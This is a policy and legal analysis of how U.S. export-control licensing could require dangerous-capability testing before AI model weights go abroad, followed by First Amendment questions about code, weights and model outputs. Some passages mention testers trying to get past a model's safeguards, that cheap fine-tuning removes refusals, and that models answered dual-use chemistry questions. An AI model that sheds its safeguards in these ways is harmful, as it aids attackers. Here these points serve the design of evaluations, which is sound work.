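BIS already requires extra information from license applicants for some kinds of items. Section 748.8, reproduced in eCFR's *Unique application and submission requirements*, lists these items, including chemicals and medicines, and a supplement describes the information BIS wants for each. BIS could add closed weights to the list and ask for a report that names the tests, the testers and the model version.

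Without that addition, BIS would have to rely on a weaker power. Section 748.6 (eCFR, *General instructions for license applications*) lets it request additional information "confirming or amplifying" what the application contains. If a developer wrote that its model refused to help with cyberattacks, BIS could ask for proof. But it would have more trouble ordering a biology test if the application didn't mention biology.

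Developers would have good reason to report their results honestly. According to *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a license is void from the day of issue if the applicant made a false or misleading statement or concealed a material fact. A developer that hid an alarming result would have exported its weights without a license. But this rule gives developers no reason to look for alarming results, so BIS would have to say which tests to run.

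Under section 748.6, the answers in an application also count as continuing statements of fact. The applicant must report any material change while the license is valid, even after the item has shipped. Suppose a developer exports its weights in January and finds in June that the model can break into well-defended networks. The developer probably has to tell BIS, although it could argue that the model hasn't changed and that it has only learned more about the model. BIS could prevent that argument by expressly requiring developers to report new test results.

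### Writing tests into the license

A license condition can apply to a model after it has left the country. If a developer trains its copy further on a server in Japan, no new file crosses the U.S. border and BIS may never receive another application. The condition could still require the developer to test the new version before using it.

BIS would have to write a testing requirement into the license explicitly. Since December 2014, it has generally left out license conditions that only repeat the EAR, such as a ban on reexports without permission, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. No other part of the EAR requires anyone to test a model's dangerous abilities, so a license without an explicit condition wouldn't require it either.

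Part 750 makes the developer responsible for telling other companies in writing about the conditions that apply to them. BIS can also require the developer to collect written acknowledgments. A Japanese cloud company could not then claim it hadn't known about a limit on who may open the weights.

BIS wrote other parts of the licensing rules with physical goods in mind, and they suit models less well. BIS limits the quantity of a commodity an exporter may ship, but not of software or technology, so a license for weights would need a condition limiting the number of copies. Licenses generally last four years, longer than most models stay near the frontier, but BIS can specify a shorter period.

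BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice. Revocation stops further exports but does not remove a copy already on a foreign server. BIS could add a condition requiring the developer to delete that copy if the developer loses the license. This would work if the developer or a cooperative host controls the server, but not if someone has stolen the weights.

Under section 750.7(i), a license condition also stops binding the exporter once the item can be exported without a license, provided the condition would not have applied to an export of that kind. If the developer publishes the weights, its duty to retest them would probably end. Under a moving threshold like the one in the January 2025 rule, another company could end that duty by publishing a stronger model. BIS could still punish earlier violations.

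### Making a test the price of an exception

License Exception AIA let some companies receive model weights without an individual license if they stored the weights securely. BIS could create a similar exception for testing. A developer that had its model tested and met a published standard could send the weights to companies from favored countries without applying for a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also require exporters to notify it of test results before they export. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) restated the terms of an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which covered certain chips going to China. An exporter had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping and provide the chip's performance figures. For weights, the notice could include the test report.

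An exception is the fastest of the three methods for a developer with a harmless model, and it treats all developers alike because BIS has to publish the terms. A developer that exports weights without meeting those terms faces the usual penalties for exporting without a license. But a developer can make an honest mistake about whether it qualifies, and BIS may not discover the mistake until the weights are abroad. BIS should therefore limit the exception to evaluation results that take little judgment to interpret.

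### The encryption precedent

Exporters already have to describe some encryption products to the government before selling them widely abroad. License Exception ENC, in section 740.17, sorts products by how sensitive they are. For ordinary products, the exporter can classify them itself and send BIS a report. For more sensitive ones, it must submit a classification request with answers to a technical questionnaire, then wait 30 days before exporting to many customers.

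The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* puts high-capacity network equipment and software customized for governments in the more sensitive group. That group also includes tools that can attack or disrupt computer networks, which is close to what officials fear from AI models. A coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters, reviews the requests.

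Several features of the procedure would suit model testing. If BIS has not objected within 30 days, the exporter may go ahead, so an official can't block a product simply by failing to act. BIS can pause the 30-day period when it needs more information. It can also ask further questions after the 30 days and suspend the exporter's right to use the exception if it gets no answer within 14 days. The exporter must submit a new request after changing the product's encryption, but not after an ordinary software patch.

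The review is weak as a capability evaluation, however. The exporter describes the product's design, but section 740.17 does not require anyone to attack the product or measure what a criminal could do with it. A design description is often enough for encryption, because an expert can learn a lot from the choice of algorithm and the length of the key. With an AI model, testers have to run it to find out whether it will help someone plan an attack on a power company, because nobody can tell that from its architecture.

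The Bureau of Industry and Security has also relaxed the review over time. Until 2010, exporters had to wait 30 days for a technical review of most mass-market products. The bureau's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced that wait with registration and annual reports, but kept the 30-day procedure for a few categories. A testing program for models could similarly start with a full review of the few most capable models, then release each generation from review as its abilities became common.

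### The chip-testing precedent

The January 2026 rule on chips for China comes closer to a capability evaluation, because it requires an outsider to run a test. BIS used to presume it would deny licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter certifies, among other things, that a qualified laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the United States. An exporter that neither provides the certification nor promises to provide it before the export still faces a presumption of denial.

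The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not own a stake in any party to the deal or gain anything from the export except its fee. It can test a sample from each batch, as long as it chooses the sample itself. It then certifies the results to the exporter, which submits them to BIS.

The rule requires the laboratory to confirm the technical specifications in the application, including processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the chip's connections, and to check that these figures are no higher than the exporter claimed. The laboratory doesn't have to look for security flaws or consider what the buyer could do with the chips, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) wrote in its press release that the testing would verify the chips' "performance and security."

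A laboratory can measure a chip's maximum speed and compare it with a limit, but a model evaluation that finds nothing dangerous is less conclusive. An evaluation can prove that a dangerous ability exists, but can only provide evidence that it doesn't, because testers who get no dangerous answer might have got one with other prompts, better tools or more time. A license for weights would therefore have to state how hard testers must try.

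The chip rule is a better model for choosing the testers, but BIS shouldn't copy the provision that lets it revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason." A laboratory that depended on this work might hesitate to report a result that officials or an important exporter disliked. BIS could protect laboratories by giving written reasons for any revocation and allowing an appeal.

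If the buyer rents out computing power, the rule also requires the exporter to verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer weights trained on the chips, without permission from BIS, to anyone not named in the license. The buyer and its customers must also promise not to give barred users, such as military-intelligence services, remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. These conditions limit who can get the models, but the exporter does not have to test what the models can do.

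BIS got these promises by licensing chips, without having to put weights on the control list, and it could try the same method for testing. When a data center in Malaysia needs a license for advanced chips, BIS could make the operator promise to host only those frontier models that have passed an evaluation. This would cover some closed weights even now, when the weights themselves need no license. But it would miss data centers that don't need a license for their chips, and it would make the operator responsible for models that other companies built.

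### Who would do the testing?

The obvious government tester is CAISI, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026. CAISSI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, so BIS could ask for CAISSI's opinion without involving another department.

CAISI has a small budget for this work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If 12 developers each submitted three models a year, CAISI would have less than $280,000 for each model, even if it spent its whole budget on their applications. By comparison, Congress was set to give BIS at least $10 million for the 2026 budget year just to enforce restrictions on advanced chips and related technology, according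 to a law firm's article on Mondaq (2026).

CAISI also lacks stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now acting director. The center has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

The White House has taken a larger role. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISI officials would start answering to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence the center's findings, while others hope the move will bring it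 more attention and money. If a license depended on those findings, developers could blame politics for their own bad results and their competitors' good ones.

CAISI can test closed models only if their developers cooperate. A valid license requirement would change this without giving CAISI new powers, because BIS could refuse an application that lacked a CAISI report.

Outside organizations could do much of the evaluation. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership with CAISI that began in February 2025. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which got around half the questions right, and that the best reached about 67 percent. Even when the models recognized that a question could have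 a harmful use, they usually answered it.

DualChem shows that a private company can build a test with the government and run it on many models. The test would not be enough for a license decision, because a model can answer chemistry questions correctly without helping a novice make a weapon. Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them, and an accredited tester would have to do the same. If BIS applied the chip rule's standard of independence, a company that sold training data to a developer might not be allowed to test that developer's models.

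### Proposals that come close

Two bills have each covered half of the idea. The ENFORCE Act dealt with exports, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill deals with testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which discusses the June executive order on voluntary testing, argues that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence."

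Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came closest to requiring evaluations through a license when he lifted the Anthropic order, but he did not make the company's promises conditions of one.

### A worked license

The following license is an illustration. BIS has not proposed it, and the test scores are invented.

A California developer has trained a closed model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It wants to put one copy in a data center near Tokyo run by a Japanese cloud company, so that its customers there get faster answers. BIS requires a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

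An accredited American laboratory with no financial interest in the developer or the cloud company runs the tests in the United States. CAISI supplies some of the questions, keeps them secret, and repeats a sample of the tests to check the laboratory's work.

The laboratory tests the exact weights that will go to Japan. It records a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so BIS can later check that the developer exported the same version. It tests the model once with its safeguards switched off and once with the safeguards that Japanese customers will face.

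The test without safeguards should count for more in this decision. Japanese customers can already send prompts to the developer's servers in Virginia, so the copy near Tokyo gives them little new. The export mainly adds the risk that someone will steal the weights or a foreign government will seize them, and a thief can remove the safeguards.

To test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the laboratory gives it 40 exercises on simulated company networks, with the same tools as the developer's best commercial product and a fixed amount of computing power. To test its ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, experts grade its answers to secret questions and judge how much the answers would help a novice. A trial with real novices would provide better evidence but would take too long.

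The laboratory compares the model with the best published one, because refusing to export a model does little good if anyone can download an equally dangerous one. If the best published model completes 8 of the 40 exercises, for example, the standard for comparison is 8.

| Result with safeguards off | Decision |
|---|---|
| 10 exercises or fewer, and no significant extra help with weapons | Approve with standard conditions |
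| 11 to 24 exercises, or some extra help with weapons | Approve only with stronger safeguards and security, after a test shows that they work |
| 25 exercises or more, or help with a step that normally stops novices | Deny |

The first row allows up to 10 exercises because a difference of two could easily be luck. A drawback of comparing closed models with published ones is that if someone publishes a very dangerous model, equally dangerous closed models will meet the standard. By then, however, an export license can no longer keep that ability from foreign users.

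The middle row fits the existing procedure well. When BIS intends to deny an application, it must tell the applicant which changes, if any, would lead it to reconsider, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. For the Tokyo copy, BIS could ask for tighter limits on how fast data can leave the servers, or for a classifier that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. The laboratory would then try to get past the new measures.

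The laboratory has 30 days to finish its report, and the developer then applies for a license. Under part 750, BIS has nine days to send the application to other agencies, which have 30 days to respond. CAISI does its checks during the agencies' 30 days. If nobody objects, BIS can decide about ten weeks after testing starts.

BIS must resolve an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but the clock stops in several situations, such as when a reviewing agency is waiting for more information from the applicant. This license therefore allows CAISI one pause of up to 14 days. If CAISI still misses its deadline, BIS decides based on the laboratory's report. Under part 750, an agency that fails to respond in time is already considered to have no objection, and the same approach would keep delays caused by CAISI's small staff from effectively blocking a license.

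The license lasts one year and covers one copy at one address. The cloud company acknowledges the license's conditions in writing. The developer must report any security breach and any new evidence that the model is more dangerous than the tests showed.

The developer must have the model tested again once further training adds 5 × 10^25 operations, which is 10 percent of the original total. For a model with one trillion parameters, that is about 8 trillion more tokens. The count is cumulative, so if the developer makes three updates of 2 × 10^25 operations each, the third brings the added training to 6 × 10^25, and the developer must test that version before using it in Japan. Otherwise, it could avoid retesting indefinitely by training in small steps.

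The two limits are the same for this model but not for others. For a model trained with 5 × 10^27 operations, 10 percent would be 5 × 10^26, so BIS would have to say whether the lower or the higher figure applied. Neither limit would catch every important change. A developer can remove many of a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training, so the license also requires a shorter test whenever the developer changes the safeguards or gives the model powerful new tools.

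### Avoiding the license

A developer could avoid both the license and the test by releasing its model only in the United States, because it would export no weights. BIS could spot this by comparing the models on sale at home with the applications it had received, but it could not fix the problem, because its power covers only exports. Congress would have to require testing before domestic release, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose. Until then, the government would depend on its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

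More developers would probably keep their weights in the United States and serve foreign users from there. BIS would receive few applications even as foreign sales grew, though it would need figures from the developers to notice this. The House's version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license this kind of use. Developers would then have to know more about their users. Anthropic has already changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to a different article on Mondaq (2026). Without a new law, the best remedy is to make the test quick enough that developers don't move their servers to avoid it.

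Publishing the weights is another way out, but a developer that does so loses its exclusive product.

Some tests would come too late to be useful. A developer might launch its model in California in March and apply to host it in Japan in September. By then millions of people might have used the model, and a test result showing it was dangerous would keep one copy out of Japan but change little else. Comparing the dates of domestic launches with the dates testers got access would show whether developers regularly gave access only after launch.

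BIS could not easily forbid a launch, but it could encourage early testing by offering a license exception only to developers that had given testers access 30 days before any release. Other developers would have to apply for a license. A court might see this as an attempt to control domestic releases, though an optional exception is easier to defend than a ban. The laboratory would also have to repeat a few tests on the final version, because an early version may be less capable.

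The threshold could miss dangerous smaller models. A developer might train one with 5 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold, that completes as many of the network exercises as the model in the example. Nobody would know unless someone had tested it. CAISI could regularly test a sample of models below the threshold, starting with published ones because it can download them without permission. If it found a dangerous closed model, BIS could send the developer an is-informed letter and then write a list entry for models of that type. BIS could also bring back the January 2025 rule that counted a larger model's training operations toward the total for a smaller model trained on its answers.

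### Secret terms and traded approvals

BIS could also undermine the scheme by negotiating different terms with each developer in private. One company might have to pass 40 exercises and another 10, and neither would know the other's terms. The White House's voluntary testing framework shows the risk of such secrecy. The White House announced on August 3, 2026 that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the test metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it in September.

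BIS needs to keep its test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen. But it can publish the abilities it tests, the scores that lead to each decision, and the deadlines. It could also publish a yearly count of approvals, denials and added safeguards. If two models with similar scores then got different decisions, at least the congressional committees that could see the individual files could notice the unequal treatment.

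Officials might also approve a license in return for something unrelated to the test, and the chip rule shows how. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the government would receive 25 percent of the revenue from H200 sales to China. The day after BIS released the rule in January, he imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips that are not for use in the United States. The rule requires a laboratory to test the chips in the United States, so chips made abroad have to enter the country on their way to China, and the tariff applies to them.

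Testing chips in the United States has security benefits, since BIS can supervise the laboratory there. But the requirement also gave the government a chance to collect its share. Critics say the arrangement violates ECRA's ban on charging fees for processing licenses, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. The government can answer that a tariff is an import tax, not a license fee.

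With models, the warning sign would be an approval that followed a payment, an investment or the end of a political dispute, with no new test and no change in safeguards. BIS could guard against this by recording the test result and the reasons for each decision, and by showing these records to the other reviewing agencies and Congress. If officials openly demanded money for a license, the developer could cite the ban on fees in court, although it may prefer to pay and get the license. Courts look for a specific prohibition like this one when a company claims that an agency has exceeded its powers.

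The same ban could make it harder to fund CAISI. BIS can require a developer to pay a private laboratory for testing, as it does for chips. But if CAISI charged developers for tests required for a license, they could argue that the charge was a banned fee for processing their applications. Unless Congress allowed such charges, it would probably have to fund CAISI's part of the testing itself.

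## Free speech objections to controlling software and weights

A testing license could be within BIS's powers under ECRA and still violate the First Amendment. A developer can make that claim in court despite ECRA's limits on judicial review. In the 1990s, three Americans challenged the government's license requirement for exporting encryption software on First Amendment grounds.

Their cases left open whether software is speech and, if it is, whether a license requirement restrains that speech or regulates what the software does and burdens speech only incidentally.

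The second question matters because it determines how skeptical a judge will be. A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops people from speaking until an official gives permission, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to rules that restrict speech because of its content. The government must then show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would serve it, and it usually loses. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny when the government's reason for a rule has nothing to do with content. The government often wins these cases, because it needs to show only that it has an important interest and that the rule doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

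### Three encryption cases

In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that contains source code for several encryption methods. The department said the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a "defense article" that needed a license.

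In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government. He assumed, without deciding, that the code and the programmers' comments in it were speech. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the government wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their messages and had no objection to the ideas in the code. Karn argued that the control was pointless because people abroad could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to weigh that argument, which he considered a disagreement with the president's foreign policy. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

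*Karn* is a trial court decision, so it does not bind other judges. President Clinton moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department while Karn's appeal was pending, and the appeals court sent the case back in 1997. The government can still cite Richey's reasoning, especially his deference on national security.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish its source code, instructions in English that explained the same steps, and a paper about the program. The State Department first said he needed a license for all three, and dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued. In 1997 a trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, found that the Commerce Department's new rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because they treated encryption software differently from other software.

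A divided appeals court agreed in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. The government argued that source code was different because it could control a computer. She replied that this argument would let "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" cancel the Constitution's protection. The rules let officials refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and offered no review in court. Officials had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline.

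Fletcher kept the holding narrow. She wrote that much software is not expressive and left open whether object code, the form a machine executes, is speech. In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson argued that most people who receive encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it. He also pointed out that the rules covered encryption hardware as well as software, which suggested the government was concerned with function.

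The opinion has no binding force today. On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The Commerce Department relaxed its encryption rules a few months later, and the larger panel never ruled on the constitutional question. The digital rights group EFF credits the encryption litigation with helping to establish that "code is speech", but at the appeals court level, support for that principle has to come from other cases.

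Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed an export license. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but an electronic version could have needed a license.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Boyce Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. A court then considers what the code can do when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will reduce them.

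Martin did not decide whether the export rules met that standard, because Commerce had just changed them. He sent the case back to the trial court. His holding on source code still binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but it doesn't settle whether a license requirement for code is constitutional.

### Rules aimed at what code does

The federal appeals court in New York accepted both parts of this reasoning in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs, and film studios sued under a 1998 copyright law. The court held that code can be speech because it conveys information to programmers. But a program can also unlock a DVD for someone who can't read its code, and the court found that the law targeted that function. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld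 an order that barred Corley from posting the program or linking to it.

*Corley* is the best precedent for treating control of a dangerous program as regulation of what the program does. It doesn't fully answer Fletcher's objection, because a judge issued the order in that case after a trial, and nobody had to ask an official for permission to publish.

The leading modern case began in 2013, when the State Department, citing export controls, told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for making guns with a 3D printer. In 2016 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the restriction while the company's suit continued, but it did not decide whether the files were speech. The company and the department settled in 2018. That year New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts.

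On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's challenge to New Jersey's 3D-printed gun law. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that the case "treads fresh ground" on protection for code. The court accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but found that the company had not alleged enough facts to show that its files were expressive. Capriel (2026) reported in *Challenge To 3D-Printed Gun Law Fails, 3rd Circ. Rules* that the ruling denies protection to "purely functional code".

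Both sides of the wider debate can use the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) judged that it improved technology companies' chances of protection, because the court confirmed that code can qualify for it. In practice the decision is less favorable to them, because a programmer in New Jersey must explain what a particular file communicates and to whom, while one who relies on *Junger* can start from a holding that source code is protected.

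The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) ask in their petition to the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" or requires further signs of expressiveness. Edwards (2026) reported in September, in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, that the Supreme Court had told New Jersey to respond. The request means the petition got past a first look, but the Court turns down many cases after asking for a response.

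### Are weights speech?

People write source code for other people as well as for machines, but a training program sets a model's weights, and no person chooses each number to express an idea. Snuffle's source code fit on fewer than four printed pages. Printing one trillion weights at 5,000 to a page would take 200 million pages, and a reader would learn little from them.

In Bernstein's case, Harold Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the court a short program for finding square roots. The program starts with a guess and keeps improving it until it is good enough. Anyone who knows the programming language can learn the method from his code. A small neural network could learn to produce the same answers, but someone looking at its weights would see only a table of decimals.

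Model weights look more like object code than source code. *Junger* concerned source code, so it doesn't settle whether weights are speech. A court that followed Krause would want facts about what the weights express.

The first argument is that weights are a means of producing speech. Nobody reads the grooves of a phonograph record, yet the government could not ban a record because of the song on it. The Supreme Court has also struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers use. The government can reply that a record reproduces a performance that someone chose to make, while a model produces answers that nobody has composed yet. Karn made a version of the tax argument, calling his disk a "tool of speech", but Richey rejected it because the tax had singled out the press. A license requirement for frontier weights would apply equally to a model that writes essays and one that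 only controls factory robots.

The research argument fits open weights better. A university lab may post weights with a paper so that others can check its results, look for hidden flaws and study how the model represents ideas. Fletcher valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it into a working model and attack it, and weights allow the same kind of peer review. But a biologist who mails a colleague a bacterial culture also helps research, and the government can require a permit for the culture without censoring the biologist. A court would have to decide whether weights are more like the paper or the culture. The lab could strengthen its case by showing that researchers learn things from the weights that they can't learn from the paper.

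Users have their own argument, because the First Amendment also protects a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver foreign communist propaganda only if the addressee asked for it. EFF argues that free expression requires access to AI tools and that restricting those tools raises the same concerns as earlier limits on encryption.

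That argument had some force against the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, because Americans lost access too. It is weaker against a license requirement for a server in Malaysia, because American users would keep access to the same model. Foreigners abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights. But the developer can claim its own right to speak to them, and Fletcher thought it clear that losing a foreign audience burdens a speaker.

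### Are a model's answers speech?

Few courts have considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit by a mother who blamed a chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. She declined because she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

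Courts can more easily apply free speech protections when a person uses AI to say something. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election content made with AI. The case was brought by the maker of a parody video, who had chosen its message and published it.

Most answers from a commercial model fall between these cases. The user chooses the question, and the developer trains the model to prefer some answers over others. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company that leaves decisions to an AI system is still expressing its own views. Developers could answer that they write detailed rules for their models' conduct and test whether the models follow them. This argument is stronger for an answer about politics, where the developer may have chosen how the model should respond, than for a recipe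 that nobody at the company has considered.

Even if a model's answers are speech, its weights may not be. A printing press isn't speech, though a law that closed every press would violate the First Amendment. The status of answers matters most for a rule on remote access, such as the one the House's Remote Access Security Act would allow, because BIS would be licensing the exchange between a model and its user. The First Amendment still wouldn't protect some uses of a model, such as breaking into a computer network, because the model would be acting on the network and not informing anyone.

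### Sending weights abroad and publishing them

The free speech objection is much weaker against a license to send closed weights abroad than against a ban on publishing weights.

| What BIS restricts | Who would receive something | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Copying closed weights to the developer's own foreign server | Nobody outside the company | Very weak |
| Placing closed weights with a foreign cloud company | A host that has usually promised not to examine them | Weak |
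| Showing weights to a foreign engineer in the United States | A colleague who may discuss and study them | Moderate |
| Answering prompts from foreign users | Users who read the answers | Moderate to strong, depending on whether answers are speech |
| Publishing weights | Anyone, including Americans | Strong |

A developer that copies closed weights from California to its own server in Malaysia communicates nothing to anyone, because it keeps the file secret. The developer could argue that the server will later produce speech for Malaysian customers, but those customers can already get the same answers from a server in the United States. A judge would probably treat an export license requirement for the weights as a rule about moving a valuable asset, like a license requirement for the chips in the server.

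A lab that posts its weights is usually trying to share its work, and a rule requiring it to get permission first would resemble the schemes that Bernstein and Junger challenged. Such a rule would also keep the weights from Americans, because both Americans and foreigners can use a public website.

To control published weights, BIS would have to write a special exception to the EAR's exclusion for published items, which would strengthen the free speech objection. A list entry that covers only closed weights treats them like other unpublished technology, but this exception would treat published weights worse than most other published technology. Patel objected to the encryption rules for a similar reason.

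If a court treated the ban as a prior restraint, the government could defend it on national security grounds, but the standard is hard to meet. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. An evaluation can show that a model makes an attack easier, but not that someone will surely carry one out.

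The government came closest to succeeding in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), when a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A judge might also block the publication of weights that gave a novice effective help with a biological weapon, but probably would not block a model that is merely better than its rivals at finding software flaws.

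The government would try to avoid this standard by arguing that weights are functional, and *Corley* and the New Jersey decision support that argument. It could also cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and gave substantial weight to the government's fears about Chinese access to Americans' data. But that law dealt with who controlled the app and didn't require anyone to get approval before posting material.

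### Does a testing condition help?

A testing condition could make a license requirement easier to defend by narrowing it. A rule that stops every frontier model from leaving the country burdens many harmless ones. If BIS refuses a license only after a test has shown a dangerous ability, it stops fewer models and has evidence for each refusal. Martin wanted this kind of evidence when he asked for harms that were more than conjectural.

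The worked license for a Tokyo data center compares the model with published ones, which would also help, because a developer would find it harder to argue that refusing a license achieved nothing. Richey thought courts should leave that argument to the president, but a judge who followed *Junger* would ask whether the control reduced the harm.

However, some tests could make a license look like a restriction on content. If experts ask a model about growing a pathogen and BIS refuses the license because the answers are too informative, BIS has based its decision on the information people could get from the model. A hacking exercise is easier to defend as a test of function, because it measures whether the model can get into a simulated network.

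The government might still win even if a court called the biological test content-based. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to terrorist groups, although it accepted that the ban restricted speech based on its content. The Court relied heavily on the government's judgment about the danger. But that law applied only to help for listed groups, while a license requirement for weights would affect every foreign host.

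Official discretion is a greater threat to a testing license, at least if the license covers publication. Fletcher cited a 1996 study in which software vendors said they had good reason to hide their complaints because they depended on the officials who granted licenses. AI developers are in a similar position. They publish views on AI policy, and Anthropic has persuaded one court that the government retaliated against it. An official who could decide case by case how much danger is acceptable could punish a critic under the pretext of caution.

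Publishing the scores at which BIS denies a license would reduce this risk. A rule that BIS denies a license when a model completes 25 exercises leaves an official little room to favor anyone. A criterion like "some extra help with weapons" leaves more room, so BIS would need written standards for the experts who grade the answers.

Licensing delays raise the other problem. Fletcher judged licenses that restrain speech by *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship. Under *Freedman*, any restraint must last only a short, fixed time, and a court must be able to review the licensing decision quickly. The censor must also be the one to go to court, though judges disagree about whether this is always required. The 90-day limit that Fletcher found inadequate still applies, and BIS can pause it. Since frontier models follow one another within months, a developer could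 lose much of the value of a release while waiting for a license.

Later case law is more favorable to the government. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system does not need all of *Freedman*'s procedures, but does need standards clear enough for a court to check whether an official followed them. A hacking test with a published score might satisfy *Thomas*, but a test of a model's output about pathogens might still require *Freedman*'s procedures.

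BIS can set firm deadlines by regulation, but it can't lift ECRA's limits on judicial review. If Congress wanted a testing license to cover publication, it would be wise to add a right to a quick hearing before a judge. For closed weights sent to a foreign server, the lack of such a hearing is much less likely to make the license requirement unconstitutional, because there may be no speech to protect.

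Developers might also object to reporting their test results, since the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought this forced the companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A developer can report that a model completed 14 of 40 exercises without taking such a position, so BIS should require only measurements, not opinions about whether AI is dangerous.

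### The Berman Amendment and Legion's complaint

Congress has also protected some exports of information by statute. The Berman Amendment, passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars the president from using IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute, to regulate "informational materials" directly or indirectly. It applies to these materials in any format, and its examples include publications, films, phonograph records, photographs, artworks and news feeds.

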